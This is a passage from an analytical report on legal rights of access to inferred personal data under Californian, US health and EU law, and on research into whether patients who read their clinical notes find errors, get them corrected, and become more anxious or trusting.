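California's consumer privacy law, the CCPA, gives residents a right to know what larger businesses have collected about them, and unlike the GDPR it explicitly lists inferences. *Opinion No. 20-303* (Bonta and Lee, 2022), from the state attorney general's office, concluded that businesses must disclose the inferences they generate internally, even when those inferences are based on public records that the businesses would not have to disclose. It answered the objection that a company does not "collect" its own conclusions by noting that the statute covers information collected *about* the consumer, not only *from* the consumer.

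An inference has to meet two conditions before a business must disclose it. The business must have drawn it from one of the many kinds of information listed in the statute, which is rarely in doubt, and must use it to create a profile of the consumer. Bonta and Lee gave the example of a shop that works out a customer's full postal code to complete a delivery and then deletes it. The shop would not have to disclose the postal code. But if a business infers someone's propensities, the inference becomes part of a profile and the business must disclose it.

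Bonta and Lee were sceptical of trade-secret objections. A company's algorithm may be a trade secret, but the law requires the company to disclose only the algorithm's conclusions about the person making the request. Nobody had shown them a concrete case in which such a conclusion was itself a trade secret. A company that refuses on this ground must prove its claim and explain the refusal with more than the words "trade secret". California courts give weight to the attorney general's opinions but need not follow them.

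The California Privacy Protection Agency also has rules on automated decisions, which took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the agency's *FSOR Appendix B*, which responds to public comments, the rules cover technology that uses computation to replace or substantially replace human decision-making when a business uses it to make a significant decision. Significant decisions include those about lending, housing, education, jobs and health care. People can ask what logic the business used and what result it reached about them. Businesses already using such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules don't cover a chatbot that only words its answers differently for someone it infers is anxious, although the right to know still applies to whatever it has saved.

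### Clinical notes

American law gives people its broadest access rights for clinical notes. A federal rule under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 forbids "information blocking", meaning interference with access to electronic health information. When the rule took effect on 5 April 2021, it covered eight kinds of notes, including progress notes. Since October 2022 it has covered nearly everything in the electronic record. In practice, notes usually appear on the patient portal, the website or app where patients see their records, as soon as the clinician signs them.

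The rule has an exception for preventing harm, but clinicians can seldom use it. To withhold notes from a patient, a licensed professional must judge in the individual case that access is reasonably likely to endanger someone's life or physical safety. Expected distress is not enough, and neither is a general policy of holding notes back for a week. If the note mentions another person, or a representative is asking for it, a risk of substantial harm is enough. This looser test can protect a woman whose abusive husband is acting as her legal representative, but not one whose husband simply knows her password.

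Therapists have more room to keep their notes private. HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, gives patients access to their records, except for psychotherapy notes, in which a mental health professional documents or analyses what a client said in a session. The exception applies only if the therapist keeps these notes apart from the rest of the medical record, and it never covers diagnosis, symptoms, treatment plan, medication or progress. A client's access therefore depends largely on where the therapist writes something down. A therapist who suspects that a client is lying about his drinking can record the suspicion in an ordinary progress note, which the client can read, or in a separate file, which he has no right to see. The law thus permits a *shadow record*, a second set of notes that the person described has no right to see.

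HIPAA also lets patients ask a provider to amend their record. The provider may refuse if it believes the record is accurate and complete, but the patient may then have a statement of disagreement attached to the unchanged record.

The European Health Data Space, an EU regulation in force since March 2025, will give patients free online access to their electronic health data as soon as a provider enters it. Access begins in March 2029 for patient summaries and prescriptions, and in March 2031 for test results, imaging and hospital discharge reports. The list does not include day-to-day progress notes, though member states may add to it, so patients may still need a GDPR request to see much of what clinicians suspect. Member states may delay access for a limited time until a professional can explain news that could seriously affect the patient's health. Patients will be able to request corrections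 online and add their own information, which the system must mark as theirs, but not change what a clinician wrote.

### One request

Suppose the woman with the sick-leave note asks the chatbot company for everything it has concluded about her. The company has a saved line, "feels pressure to work when sick", a background summary of her chats, and the reasoning the model wrote before answering her, which mentions a possible chronic illness.

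If she lives in Lyon, the company should send her the saved line within a month, since *Nowak* covers opinions about her. It should also send her what the background summary contains about her. A shortened version, like the memory summary that OpenAI shows its users, would probably not satisfy the law, because the data must be complete enough for her to check. The reasoning text is personal data too if the company still has it. If the company argued that the text would reveal how its model works, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* would require it to take that argument to a regulator or court. She probably would not be entitled to an explanation of why the model inferred that she is under pressure, because rewording an email is not a decision with significant effects. If her employer used the chatbot's conclusions to decide whom to dismiss, she would have a strong claim to one.

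If she lives in Los Angeles, the company has 45 days to respond, which it can extend to 90. The saved line meets both of Bonta and Lee's conditions, since the company drew it from her messages and uses it to predict what she will want. The summary should meet them too. It is less clear that the reasoning text does, because the company could say it used the guess about illness only to choose the tone of one reply, much as the shop used the postal code. That comparison looks weak when the guess is about her health, and weaker still if the company has kept the text.

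No medical rule would help her. HIPAA and the information-blocking rule apply to health care providers and certain related organisations, and a company selling a general chatbot to the public is normally not one of these. If her doctor had typed the same suspicion of chronic illness into her chart, she could probably have read it on her phone that evening.

The law is least clear about conclusions that exist only as numbers, partly because regulators have mostly argued about a different set of numbers, the model's *weights*. Weights are the values a model learns in training, and they are the same for every user. In *Do LLMs Contain Personal Information?*, Francis, Do and Gray describe how Hamburg's data protection authority argued in 2024 that weights hold no personal data, since training turns text into "abstract mathematical representations" that no longer refer to particular people. Denmark's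 regulator had taken a similar view. The technology lawyer David Rosenthal disagrees, arguing that the answer depends on whether the people who see a model's output can identify someone from it. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings the EU's national regulators together, concluded that the answer varies from model to model.

California has tried to settle this by statute. Since January 2025 its definition of personal information has included "abstract digital formats", which the California Privacy Protection Agency (2024) listed as compressed or encrypted files, metadata and AI systems that can output personal information. An earlier draft, described in an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, named "the model weights of artificial neural networks" instead. Francis and colleagues think the final wording leaves open whether a model itself contains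 personal information, because the law refers to systems and its drafters seem to have cared mainly about the systems' outputs.

The inference that the woman is ill is in the numbers the model computes while reading her message. It is in the weights only if the company has trained a model on her chats. Hamburg's argument does not fit these numbers well, because the company can tie them to her account, and by *Nowak*'s test they probably relate to her through their effect on the reply. But they usually last only seconds. The GDPR's preamble says organisations should not keep personal data just to answer possible requests, and California does not require businesses to keep information they would ordinarily discard. By the time she asks, the company can truthfully reply that it has no such data.

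Some companies may store such numbers, for instance as an index for searching past chats. She would then have a better claim, and California's new definition would make it hard for the company to object on the basis of format alone. But she could not understand thousands of decimals, and the GDPR requires an intelligible answer, so the company might have to train a probe to read the numbers and report what it found. The result would be a new inference, while the right of access covers data that a company already holds. None of these laws clearly requires the company to make a new inference to answer her request.

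## Whether people who read their records find and correct errors

Letting people read their records improves the records only if readers notice errors and someone then fixes them. Studies of open notes measure different parts of this process. A *perceived error* is something a reader believes is wrong, whether or not anyone has checked. An error is *confirmed* when someone with other evidence, such as a clinician who looks up the test result, agrees that the record is wrong. A record is *corrected* when someone has changed it. A patient can perceive an error that isn't there, a doctor can confirm an error and never amend the note, and a clinic can reword an accurate note to satisfy a patient.

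### How many readers think they have found a mistake

The largest survey is by Bell, Delbanco and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors in Electronic Health Record Ambulatory Care*. In 2017 they invited 136,815 patients of the three health systems that had piloted open notes in 2010. About 22% answered, and 22,889 of those had read at least one note in the past year and completed the questions about errors. Of these readers, 4,830 (21%) said they had ever found what they thought was a mistake in their notes, not counting typing errors, and 2,043 of them (42%) called the worst mistake somewhat or very serious.

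The 42% (2,043 people) is a share of those who had found a mistake. Those 2,043 people are 8.9% of all readers, and the 480 who chose "very serious" are 2.1%.

These figures don't give an error rate per note, because some patients had been able to read their notes for seven years and the question covered all of that time. Among people who had read only one note in the past year, 10% reported a mistake, compared with 27% of those who had read four or more. People who had found mistakes may also have been more likely to respond, but even if nobody who ignored the invitation had found one, 3.5% of everyone invited would have. Another 13% of readers were not sure whether they had found a mistake, and the survey could not count errors that readers didn't notice.

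Other surveys give quite different shares. *Assessment of Patients’ Ability to Review Electronic Health Record Information*, a smaller study from 2021, found 12% (26 of 210 patients). In Norway, *Users’ Experiences With Online Access to Electronic Health Records* (Wang, Kristiansen and colleagues, 2023) found 27% among patients treated only for physical conditions and 49% among those who had received mental health care.

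At two of the three American health systems, Bell and colleagues asked people who had found a serious mistake to describe it. They classified 356 descriptions of very serious mistakes. The table shows the main kinds, and some descriptions fit two kinds.

| Kind of mistake | Share of the 356 | Example from a patient |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, past or present | 27.5% | The notes gave lung cancer to someone who had never had it but had once had a collapsed lung |
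| Medical history and symptoms | 23.9% | The doctor recorded no hand pain in a pianist who had come about hand pain |
| Medicines and allergies | 14.0% | The dose for an infusion was wrong by a factor of ten |
| Tests, procedures and results | 8.4% | The doctor had read a summary listing two cancerous lymph nodes, but the full report listed three |
| Physical examination | 6.7% | The notes described examinations that never took place |
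| Social history | 6.7% | The record had someone who was six years sober drinking socially |
| Conversations that did not happen | 6.7% | The clinician claimed to have explained the risks of an injection |
| Notes about another patient | 6.5% | A clinic had mixed up two patients with the same name |
| Wrong side of the body | 3.4% | The notes named the wrong eye for an operation |

Few of these examples are complaints about a doctor's reasoning. Even under "diagnosis", many patients objected that the record misstated which conditions they had been told they had.

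### How many of the mistakes are real

Bell and colleagues did not check patients' reports against the records, so their survey measures perceived errors. They cite a study that gives some support to patients who say their records describe examinations and conversations that never happened. Researchers sent actors posing as patients to unsuspecting doctors, recorded the visits, and found that some of what the doctors wrote down had not taken place. Electronic templates are a likely cause, because they can fill in a complete examination unless the doctor deletes the parts she skipped.

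A year-long pilot that added a feedback form to the notes of 41 doctors came closer to measuring confirmed errors. According to OpenNotes, the movement that promotes sharing notes with patients, 44% of patients read their notes, and one in 12 of those readers used the form. Of those who did, 23% reported a possible safety concern, most often about medicines or existing health problems. Clinicians reviewed these concerns and judged 64% to be definite or possible safety problems. Of the cases that staff then confirmed with the patient, 57% led to a change in the record or in the patient's care.

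For every thousand patients, roughly 440 read their notes, 37 used the form, eight raised a safety concern, five had that concern upheld, and perhaps three saw something change. Very few readers raised safety concerns, but those who did were right fairly often.

The 64% is an uncertain measure of how often patients were right. It includes concerns that the reviewers considered only possible, and the reviewers belonged to the team testing the form, as AHRQ PSNet (2017), a US government website on patient safety, notes. But the reviewers would not have counted a harmless mistake that a patient correctly reported, such as a wrong occupation. Although the form was little used, it brought in several times as many reports as the clinicians' online system for reporting adverse events.

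### Whether anyone changes the record

Two teaching hospitals in the American Northeast, one for adults and one for children, and a hospital network in the Southeast later tried a similar online form on a larger scale. Patients and families sent 1,440 reports after reading notes, and 27% of the reports named a possible inaccuracy. Because this is a share of reports, it does not measure how many readers find mistakes and cannot be compared with the 21% in the survey. The senders considered the inaccuracy important or very important in 58% of these reports. The most common subjects were symptoms and past medical problems, at 21% each, followed by medicines at 18% and missing information at 15%.

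At the adult hospital, 55% of the reported inaccuracies led to a change in the record or in care, and at the children's hospital 67% did. Together, the two hospitals made about 200 changes from nearly 1,200 reports. The network had no data on whether reports led to changes. The hospital figures are the best evidence that reading leads to corrections. A change shows that someone took the report seriously, but a clinic might add a detail to a note that was not wrong, or change a treatment and leave the note alone. The figures also cover only people who found the form and filled it in.

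Patients' satisfaction is a poorer guide to whether errors are corrected. Blease and colleagues state that 85% of patients who contacted their doctor about an error were satisfied with how the matter was resolved, but the numbers they give, 231 of 331, come to 70%. The 231 may be a misprint for 281, which is 85% of 331.

*When doctors share visit notes with patients* (Bell, Mejilla and colleagues, 2016) reports a survey of 4,592 patients who had read their notes, taken at the end of the first open notes pilot. Of these, 331 had contacted the doctor's office about a note for any reason. More than half of the 331 (54%) wanted something explained, and 29%, or about 96 people, wanted to report what they thought was an error. The 85% who were satisfied appears to be a share of all 331, although the abstract puts it beside the 29%, so it is easy to misread as a share of those reporting errors.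 The paper does not report how many of the 96 were satisfied or how many had their notes changed.

Some patients who tried to correct a record failed. One person in the 2017 survey by Bell and colleagues told a clinician that the clinic itself had cancelled several appointments in a row, but the notes still described them as missed by the patient. Another felt faint during a visit and found a note stating that she denied feeling lightheaded. She called the department and never heard back. Others spent months getting a mistake removed, and a few changed doctors.

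Correcting an error in one place may also leave it in others, because clinicians copy old notes into new ones and send records to each other. One patient took penicillin for a throat infection while they had glandular fever, and came out in a rash. The record has listed a penicillin allergy ever since. The patient believes the combination caused the rash, but two later doctors have mentioned the allergy as a fact. The allergy was an inference, but it looked like an observation in the record, and later readers could not see that it rested on a single rash. An allergy test might settle whether the patient is right.

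### Who finds errors, and who stays silent

People who think they have found a serious mistake in a record often don't report it. In a 2016 survey of patients and families at two hospitals in the northeastern United States, 342 of the 627 readers who thought they had found one had contacted the clinician. The most common barriers were not knowing how to report a mistake (61%) and not wanting to seem a troublemaker (34%). In the first open notes pilot, 129 people considered contacting the office about their notes but didn't. Most thought the matter was unimportant, did not want to waste the doctor's time or planned to raise it at the next visit, but 18% were afraid of angering the doctor or of getting worse care.

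Clinicians may therefore see few signs of the errors patients perceive. In *Open Notes in Swedish Psychiatric Care (Part 2)*, a survey of staff, 47% knew of no patient who had contacted them or their unit with questions about their notes, and another 48% said this happened less than once a month. Staff could easily take this to mean that the notes are accurate.

In the survey by Bell and colleagues, 26% of readers with a master's degree or doctorate reported a mistake, compared with 12% of those who had not gone beyond high school. Among people who worked in health care, 31% reported one, compared with 19% of others. Doctors are unlikely to write more accurate notes about less educated patients, so these patients probably miss more errors or hesitate to call them errors. Default access may therefore do most to correct the records of people who were already well placed to look after themselves.

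Readers in fair or poor health were almost twice as likely as healthier ones to report finding a serious mistake, after the researchers adjusted for age, education and the number of notes read. This difference may well reflect real errors, since a long illness adds more diagnoses, medicines and referrals to a record, any of which could be wrong. But in the 2016 survey, among readers who had found a serious mistake, those in poorer health were less likely than others to tell their clinician. Black and Asian readers and those of other or multiple races were also less likely to do so, with about half the odds of white readers.

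### Asking patients to check their medicines

None of the studies above compared records that patients had checked with records they had not. Researchers have made this comparison in randomised trials with medication lists, which are often wrong and which patients can check against what they take. In an earlier study at Geisinger, the Pennsylvania health system that took part in the open notes pilot, 369 of 414 patients (89%) wanted a change to their list when someone asked them about it. Far fewer patients (21%) recalled finding a mistake in their notes, partly because medication lists go out of date quickly and partly because someone had asked the Geisinger patients about their lists.

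Schnipper, Gandhi and colleagues studied 11 primary care practices between 2005 and 2007, within a larger trial that randomly assigned whole practices (*Effects of an online personal health record on medication accuracy and safety*, 2012). Intervention practices received a module that prompted patients to review their medication list online and mark errors. The module turned their answers into an "eJournal" that the doctor could use to update the list at the next visit. Three weeks later, the researchers phoned patients to find out what they were taking. On average, 42% of an intervention patient's medicines had unexplained discrepancies, compared with 51% in the control group, according to a summary by UConn Health.

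The difference was larger for discrepancies that could cause severe harm. *The Use and Effects of Electronic Health Tools for Patient Self-Monitoring*, a 2018 review, reports that the risk of these was about 70% lower in the module group. The confidence interval runs from an 8% to a 90% reduction, so the size of this effect is very uncertain. Of the three trials in the review that looked at medication discrepancies or changes to treatment, only this one found that the tool reduced discrepancies.

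Schnipper and colleagues' result comes from an *on-treatment* sub-study, meaning that they examined people who had used the module, in this case 267 patients who had submitted an eJournal, rather than everyone whose practice had been assigned it. Random assignment makes groups alike on average at the start, but selecting the users in one group can undo that. People who review a list online may keep better track of their medicines anyway, and might have had fewer discrepancies without the module. Even if the module caused the whole nine-point difference, that would be the benefit to a person who uses it, and the benefit to a practice that offers it would be smaller.

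A later trial of a similar idea found no benefit. In *Evaluation of a Web-Based Medication Reconciliation Application Within a Primary Care Setting*, Gionfriddo, Hu and colleagues (2022) tested an application called MedTrue at six Geisinger clinics, three of which were randomly assigned to use it. Patients viewed their medication list through the patient portal before a visit or on a tablet in the waiting room, removing medicines they no longer took and adding missing ones. The nurse then saw their changes beside the official list and could save them to the record. After the visit, a pharmacist who did not know which clinics used MedTrue interviewed patients for up to an hour to establish what they took.

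The list was fully accurate for 8 of 106 patients (7.5%) at the MedTrue clinics and 9 of 118 (7.6%) at the other clinics. Yet 85% of the 1,450 patients who answered a survey about MedTrue agreed that it had helped them create an accurate list.

The process seems to have been weakest at getting patients' corrections into the record. Over 13 months, 4,005 of the 7,342 patients who used MedTrue proposed removing at least one medicine, an average of 3.6 each, or about 14,400 in total. Staff used the application for more patients but removed only about 7,400 medicines in it. They may have been right to keep some of the others, since a patient who has stopped taking a blood pressure drug may need to start again. But the application also loaded slowly and was not part of their usual routine, and all 18 staff who answered a survey were dissatisfied with it. One nurse recalled that patients who had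 deleted a medicine in the waiting room became frustrated when staff went over it with them again.

Patients were also better at spotting a wrong entry than a missing one. Only 8% of those who used MedTrue added a medicine, yet the pharmacists found at least one missing from the lists of 40% of the patients they interviewed at those clinics. The interviewed patients were older and took more medicines than most, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. Still, seeing a drug on the list can remind patients that they stopped taking it, but they have to remember a missing drug without a prompt.

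Several differences could explain why one trial found a benefit and the other did not. Schnipper and colleagues measured patients who had chosen to submit a review, whereas most MedTrue users received a tablet while they waited. Also, by 2018, Geisinger patients at the control clinics who used the portal could already report changes to their medicines in a questionnaire before a visit. The trial there therefore compared two ways of asking patients, one of which reached more of them.

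The MedTrue trial was also too small to rule out a benefit. Gionfriddo and colleagues had planned for 300 patients on the assumption that about half of the lists would be accurate, but hardly any were, and they stopped early at 224 because recruitment was difficult. The results are compatible with MedTrue more than doubling the odds of an accurate list, or more than halving them. A fully accurate list is also a strict standard for people who take 11 or 12 medicines each, because a list with three of its four mistakes fixed still counts as inaccurate. However, the share of medicines with a discrepancy was about 40% in both groups, so this more forgiving measure showed no benefit either. Schnipper and colleagues found that their module helped, but 42% of its users' medicines still had a discrepancy afterwards, although the two teams counted discrepancies slightly differently.

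### What a reader is in a position to judge

In *Patient identification of diagnostic safety blindspots and participation in "good catches"*, Bell, Bourgeois and colleagues reexamined the descriptions from the 2017 survey for problems that clinicians would have had trouble seeing without the patient. They found 962, reported by 774 people. In 44% of these, the patient and the clinician had different accounts of the symptoms, the history or the diagnosis. Another 38% were omissions, and 14% concerned events outside the visit, such as a test that the doctor had planned but never ordered.

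One doctor wrote "dizziness" for a patient who had come about a sudden loss of coordination when walking, which turned out to be multiple sclerosis. Another recommended a follow-up test for a low haemoglobin level until the patient mentioned giving blood two days before the visit. In both cases the doctor needed information from the patient but was still the one who could interpret it.

Readers are less able to check the conclusions in their records. A woman can reliably say that she has never been diagnosed with lung cancer, but not whether a shadow on her scan is a tumour. Estimates of risk are even harder to check. If a record gives a man a 20% chance of a heart attack within ten years and he stays well, the estimate was not necessarily wrong, because four out of five men with that risk should stay well. He can still check the facts used to make it, such as whether he smokes or whether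 his father had heart disease.

Statements about feelings and intentions fall in between. Some psychiatric patients find inaccurate accounts of their emotions in their notes, and they usually know more about those emotions than the clinician does. But the man in the emergency room who denied a suicide attempt might also have said his notes were wrong.

The same division applies to the chatbot's two conclusions about the woman with the sick-leave note. She knows better than anyone whether she feels pressure to work while ill. She can point to her toddler's viruses, but she cannot rule out an illness that no doctor has found. People's ratings of how accurately an AI system describes them are also perceptions, and they deserve more trust when the inference is about feelings than when it is about a medical condition.

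Bell and colleagues concede that some of the errors patients perceive are disagreements. This matters little for reports of the wrong patient, the wrong side of the body or the wrong medicine, which make up as much as a quarter of the very serious mistakes they classified. It matters more when a note calls someone uncooperative or says they decided against an operation, because the patient and the clinician may remember the conversation differently and no test can settle who is right.

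Correction is the wrong remedy for a dispute of that kind, because it would replace one person's account with the other's. The patient who had been sober for six years suggested that patients write their own note of each appointment, to be read beside the doctor's. The OpenNotes group has since tried something similar. *Ten years on*, a 2025 review of patients' role in diagnosis, describes a form on which patients write their medical history and list their problems before a visit, so that the clinician can include their account when first writing the note. Patients and clinicians both responded well to it.

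## What reading the record does to trust and distress

Researchers have tested whether open notes frighten patients or damage their trust in the people treating them. In randomised trials, patients given access to their notes differ little from the rest in fear or trust. In surveys of people who have read their records, many general medicine patients are grateful and few are distressed, but people in mental health care report far more hurt and anger.

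### A trial at a heart-failure clinic

One of the first randomised trials of online records took place in Denver. Ross, Moore and colleagues (2004), in *Providing a Web-based Online Medical Record with Electronic Communication Capabilities to Patients*, enrolled 107 of a heart-failure clinic's 394 patients, about half as many as they had planned. They gave 54 of these patients, chosen at random, a password to a website with their doctors' notes, their test results, a guide to heart failure and a way to message the nurses. The other 53 continued with their usual care. The clinic did not tell its doctors who was in which group.

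The main measure was self-efficacy, a patient's confidence in managing the illness, scored from 0 to 100. After a year the access group averaged 91 and the control group 85. Ross and colleagues had decided beforehand that a difference of less than 7.7 points was too small to matter, and this difference could also have been due to chance (p = 0.08). Patients with access did score higher on following medical advice, at 85 against 78. The average at the start was 82, so slightly more than half of that gap came from a decline in the control group.

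Patients with access also rated their doctors a little higher for understanding their problems (4.6 out of 5, versus 4.2) and for explaining what they were doing (4.5 versus 4.1). Neither difference was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of questions they had asked. Both groups rated their confidence in their doctors' competence, the question closest to trust, at 4.5.

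The access group made 20 visits to the emergency department and the control group made eight, which was worrying. However, the 20 visits came from 11 people and the eight from seven, so much of the gap came from a few people going repeatedly. Only four of the 20 visits came within a week of the patient using the website, which makes it unlikely that alarming notes sent many people to hospital. Access might still have made patients more watchful in general, which could lead to visits long after a login. But the two groups had almost the same number of hospital admissions (22 and 21) and the same number of deaths (six each), and Ross and colleagues thought it implausible that the website caused the extra visits.

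Only one patient complained about what he read. He disagreed with a statement about how much he drank and asked to have it amended, and the clinic documented his concerns.

### Why two reviews of the trials differ in tone

The Denver website came with messaging and a guide, so the trial could not separate the effect of reading notes from the effect of being able to write to a nurse. Most later trials have the same problem because they are *bundled trials*, which give record access together with other services.

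*Impact of providing patients access to electronic health records* (Neves, Freise and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 20 trials with 17,387 participants and concluded that access can improve patient safety and lower blood sugar in people with diabetes. Cochrane's *Adult patient access to electronic health records* (2021) reviewed ten trials, nine of which combined access with other features. It concluded that access may make little or no difference to how satisfied or empowered patients feel, and rated the evidence as low or very low in quality.

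The reviews hardly disagree on satisfaction, which Neves and colleagues found improved in two trials but not in two others. They differ in tone mainly because of blood sugar. Neves and colleagues pooled six trials with 950 participants and found that access lowered HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over the past few months, by about 0.3 percentage points. Cochrane's reviewers thought the trials were too different to pool and saw little or no effect when they considered them separately. Pooling can reveal a small benefit that each trial is too small to detect, so something probably did lower these patients' blood sugar, but it is much less clear that reading a record did. In one of the pooled trials, patients also had half a day of training, devices that uploaded their readings and a care manager to message. In another, which had only 26 patients, a glucose meter sent readings to the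 patient's phone, which gave feedback.

Neves and colleagues were also more generous in what they counted. More than 7,000 of their 17,387 participants come from a single trial, larger than any in the Cochrane review, that combined laboratory results with reminders about overdue tests and reports to doctors. They report that six of the 11 trials that measured outcomes such as satisfaction and empowerment found a benefit on at least one of them. That standard is easy to meet, because a trial that measures ten unrelated outcomes has roughly a one-in-five chance of a "significant" benefit on at least one even if access does nothing. They also seem to have counted the Denver trial twice, since their list has two heart-failure trials from 2004, by overlapping teams, each with 54 patients in one group and 53 in the other.

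### Anxiety in the trials

Cochrane's reviewers found no trial that had studied anxiety, worry or depression more than anecdotally, even though distress is the harm clinicians most often predict. They had searched only for trials published from 2000 onwards. Neves and colleagues went back further and found a 1999 trial by Jones and colleagues that measured anxiety among 525 cancer patients having radiotherapy. Some used a touch screen to read general information about cancer, and others could also read a summary of their own record. Patients who saw only general information were more anxious than those who could also see their record. Access to the record made no difference to depression. These patients apparently found their own record less alarming than general reading about cancer, though this comparison doesn't show how reading the record compares with using no screen at all.

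A newer trial comes closer to testing access alone. In *Providing Mobile Patient Access to Their Electronic Secondary Care Patient Record*, Chadwick, Sawant and colleagues (2025) recruited 102 adults with cystic fibrosis, an inherited disease that damages the lungs and digestion, at a specialist unit in Leeds. Half got an app showing their consultations, letters, medicines and test requests. The team sent no reminders to use it. Six months later, 91 people completed the questionnaires a second time. The table gives the scores from both rounds.

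| Measure | Access group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety (lower is better) | 4 → 3 | 3 → 5 |
| Depression (lower is better) | 4 → 3 | 6 → 7 |
| Dealing with clinicians (higher is better) | 46 → 49 | 44 → 47 |
| Social functioning (higher is better) | 72 → 67 | 61 → 61 |
| Health perceptions (higher is better) | 61 → 56 | 44 → 56 |

Chadwick and colleagues found no effect on anxiety, depression or trust. Their trust scale measures how effective patients feel in their dealings with doctors, which is related to trust but not quite the same.

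Two of the quality-of-life scores, social functioning and health perceptions, fell in the access group. Chadwick and colleagues suggest that reading the record may have made people think more about their illness and withdraw a little. A simpler explanation is that the access group scored higher on both measures before anyone had logged in, and unusually high scores tend to drift back towards the average. After six months the two groups did not differ significantly on either measure.

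Of the 40 patients with access who answered the question, 39 wanted to keep it. But 94 of the 100 people who filled in the opening questionnaire had already agreed that access was a good idea, so the trial included few sceptics. It was also small. Chadwick and colleagues planned it to detect a difference of 0.6 standard deviations, a fairly large effect, so it could easily have missed a modest rise in anxiety.

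### What readers of ordinary notes report

About 5,500 patients answered surveys at the end of the first open notes pilot. *Let's Talk About Your Note* reports that 99% of them wanted the practice to continue and that none of the doctors chose to stop. *Technology-Assisted Patient Access to Clinical Information* reports that between 77% and 87% of patients at the three sites felt more in control of their care, although 14% of those at Harborview Medical Center in Seattle found the notes confusing.

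The doctors in the pilot were volunteers. *Sharing Physician Notes Through an Electronic Portal* compared their patients at the Pennsylvania site with patients of doctors in the same practices who had not volunteered, and who outnumbered the volunteers. A doctor who already gets on well with her patients, or who writes tactful notes, has less to fear from letting patients read them. The pilot's results are therefore probably better than they would be if every doctor had to take part.

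*When doctors share visit notes with patients* has the most direct figures on trust from the same pilot. Of 4,592 patients who had read a note, 37% felt better about their doctor afterwards and 62% felt the same, leaving about 1% in neither group. Of the doctors, 51% thought their patients trusted them more. Patients were more likely to feel better about their doctor if they were older, male, non-white, in poorer health or less educated. Perhaps these patients had more doubts to begin with, and the notes eased them. But less educated patients also report fewer mistakes in their notes, so they may have missed mistakes that would have lowered their trust.

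By 2017 the three health systems had opened the notes of nearly all their outpatient clinicians, so the volunteers no longer dominated. *OpenNotes After 7 Years* (Walker, Leveille and colleagues, 2019) examined how readers felt, using the systems' survey from that year, which also supplied the main figures on perceived errors. Among 22,947 people who had read at least one note in the past year, 3.3% were very confused by what they read and 4.8% were more worried, while 73% said that reading notes was very important for taking care of their health. A larger share, 11%, were very concerned about privacy.

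These low figures depend partly on the cutoff Walker and colleagues chose. Patients rated their confusion from 0 to 10, and only those who chose 8 or more counted as very confused. The health systems also let clinicians opt out or block individual notes, so patients may never have seen some of the notes most likely to upset them. Fewer than half of the patients at each site had a portal account, and most of those invited did not answer.

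Few people seem to have avoided their notes out of fear. Walker and colleagues also heard from 763 portal users who had not read any notes, and about half had forgotten or never known that they could. In Leeds, 14 of the 100 people who answered the opening questionnaire said they might not want access because they were afraid of learning something bad about their health. Eight people with access never logged in, but nobody gave this fear as a reason afterwards.

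### Reading a test result alone

Most of these surveys are about notes that patients read after a visit, when they have already heard the news. But *Patient-Reported Experiences With Viewing and Understanding Test Results in Patient Portals* (2026) found that most American patients who received test results in 2024 saw them before any clinician had spoken to them, and that only a third had been offered a choice about how they would get their results.

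Patients generally like being able to read their records. Steitz, Turer and colleagues (2023), in *Perspectives of Patients About Immediate Access to Test Results*, surveyed 8,139 people at four American medical centres, and 96% wanted their results immediately, even if no clinician had looked at them. After reading their results, 46% felt less worried and 7.5% felt more worried. Among people whose results were not clearly normal, 16.5% felt more worried.

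*Patient Anxiety About Immediately Released Laboratory Test Results* (Suresh, Steitz and colleagues, October 2026), a much larger study of 13,898 patients in Nashville, used hospital records to confirm that people had opened their results. It found that 28% had been at least somewhat anxious while waiting, and that 4.6% were more anxious after reading their results than before. This matters for proposals to hold results back for a week, because in this study waiting upset far more people than reading did. The comparison is a little rough, since patients reported how they had felt while waiting only after they knew their results.

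In Nashville, Suresh and colleagues found no clear link between abnormal results in general and a rise in anxiety, though Steitz and colleagues had found one. The two teams defined "abnormal" differently. Steitz and colleagues asked patients whether the result was normal, while Suresh and colleagues used the records, where two-thirds of patients had at least one abnormal result in 45 days. Many of those results were probably only slightly outside the usual range and did not trouble anyone. Tests that could diagnose cancer did raise anxiety, as did being anxious beforehand. Four in five of the people who became more anxious still planned to open their next results straight away.

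A positive genetic test for inherited cancer needs more interpretation than a cholesterol reading, because it often means a higher chance of a disease that the person does not have and may never get. In Bell, Pipito and colleagues' *Patient experiences with hereditary cancer genetic test result release* (2026), patients at the University of Pennsylvania could choose between seeing the result as soon as it was ready and having a genetic counsellor review it first. Of the 153 who answered the survey, 113 had chosen to see it at once, but 61 of them saw it alone because counsellors reached the others first. When asked about any future test, 42 of the 61 (69%) wanted a clinician involved.

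One of the people who read the report alone thought it meant they had a dangerous mutation, and searched the internet even though the counsellor had warned them not to. Their father, who would normally have reassured them, had died of pancreatic cancer. The counsellor called within the hour and explained that the mutation was not significant.

The survey had a response rate of 11%, and too few people had positive results to say whether reading a result alone made them more anxious. Six of the 12 who read it alone felt a good or great deal of anxiety, compared with three of the 14 who heard from a clinician. But the change of mind is plausible. Involving a clinician did not have to mean waiting for an appointment, since the most popular choice for next time was to see the result in the portal with a message from the clinician. The researchers cite a 2022 survey with a similar pattern, in which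 57% of patients accepted learning the result of a throat swab through the portal and 17% accepted it for a cancer test.

Most inferences about a person are more like a genetic test result than a throat swab result, because they are uncertain and easy to misread. *Patient Experiences With Online Laboratory Test Presentations From Access to Activation* (2026) describes a woman who saw an abnormal result on a weekend, concluded that she had cancer, and had to wait until the next working day for her doctor to tell her otherwise.

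### Patients in mental health care

In surveys, people in mental health care report much worse experiences. *Experiences from patients in mental healthcare accessing their electronic health records* (Fagerlund, Bärkås and colleagues, 2024) analysed 6,157 responses from Estonia, Finland, Norway and Sweden, which all have national patient portals. Of these patients, 47.9% thought they had found an error in their records and 35% had felt offended by something they read. While 45% had had a very positive experience with their record, 29.5% had had a very negative one.

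In every country, at least 69% still agreed that access helped them trust their clinicians more. In Sweden 38% had felt offended, so some patients there must have both taken offence and gained trust from the same record. An insulting entry does not always outweigh the benefit of reading the rest. But a patient can trust her current psychiatrist and remain angry at one who wrote about her years ago, and the survey question did not distinguish current clinicians from past ones.

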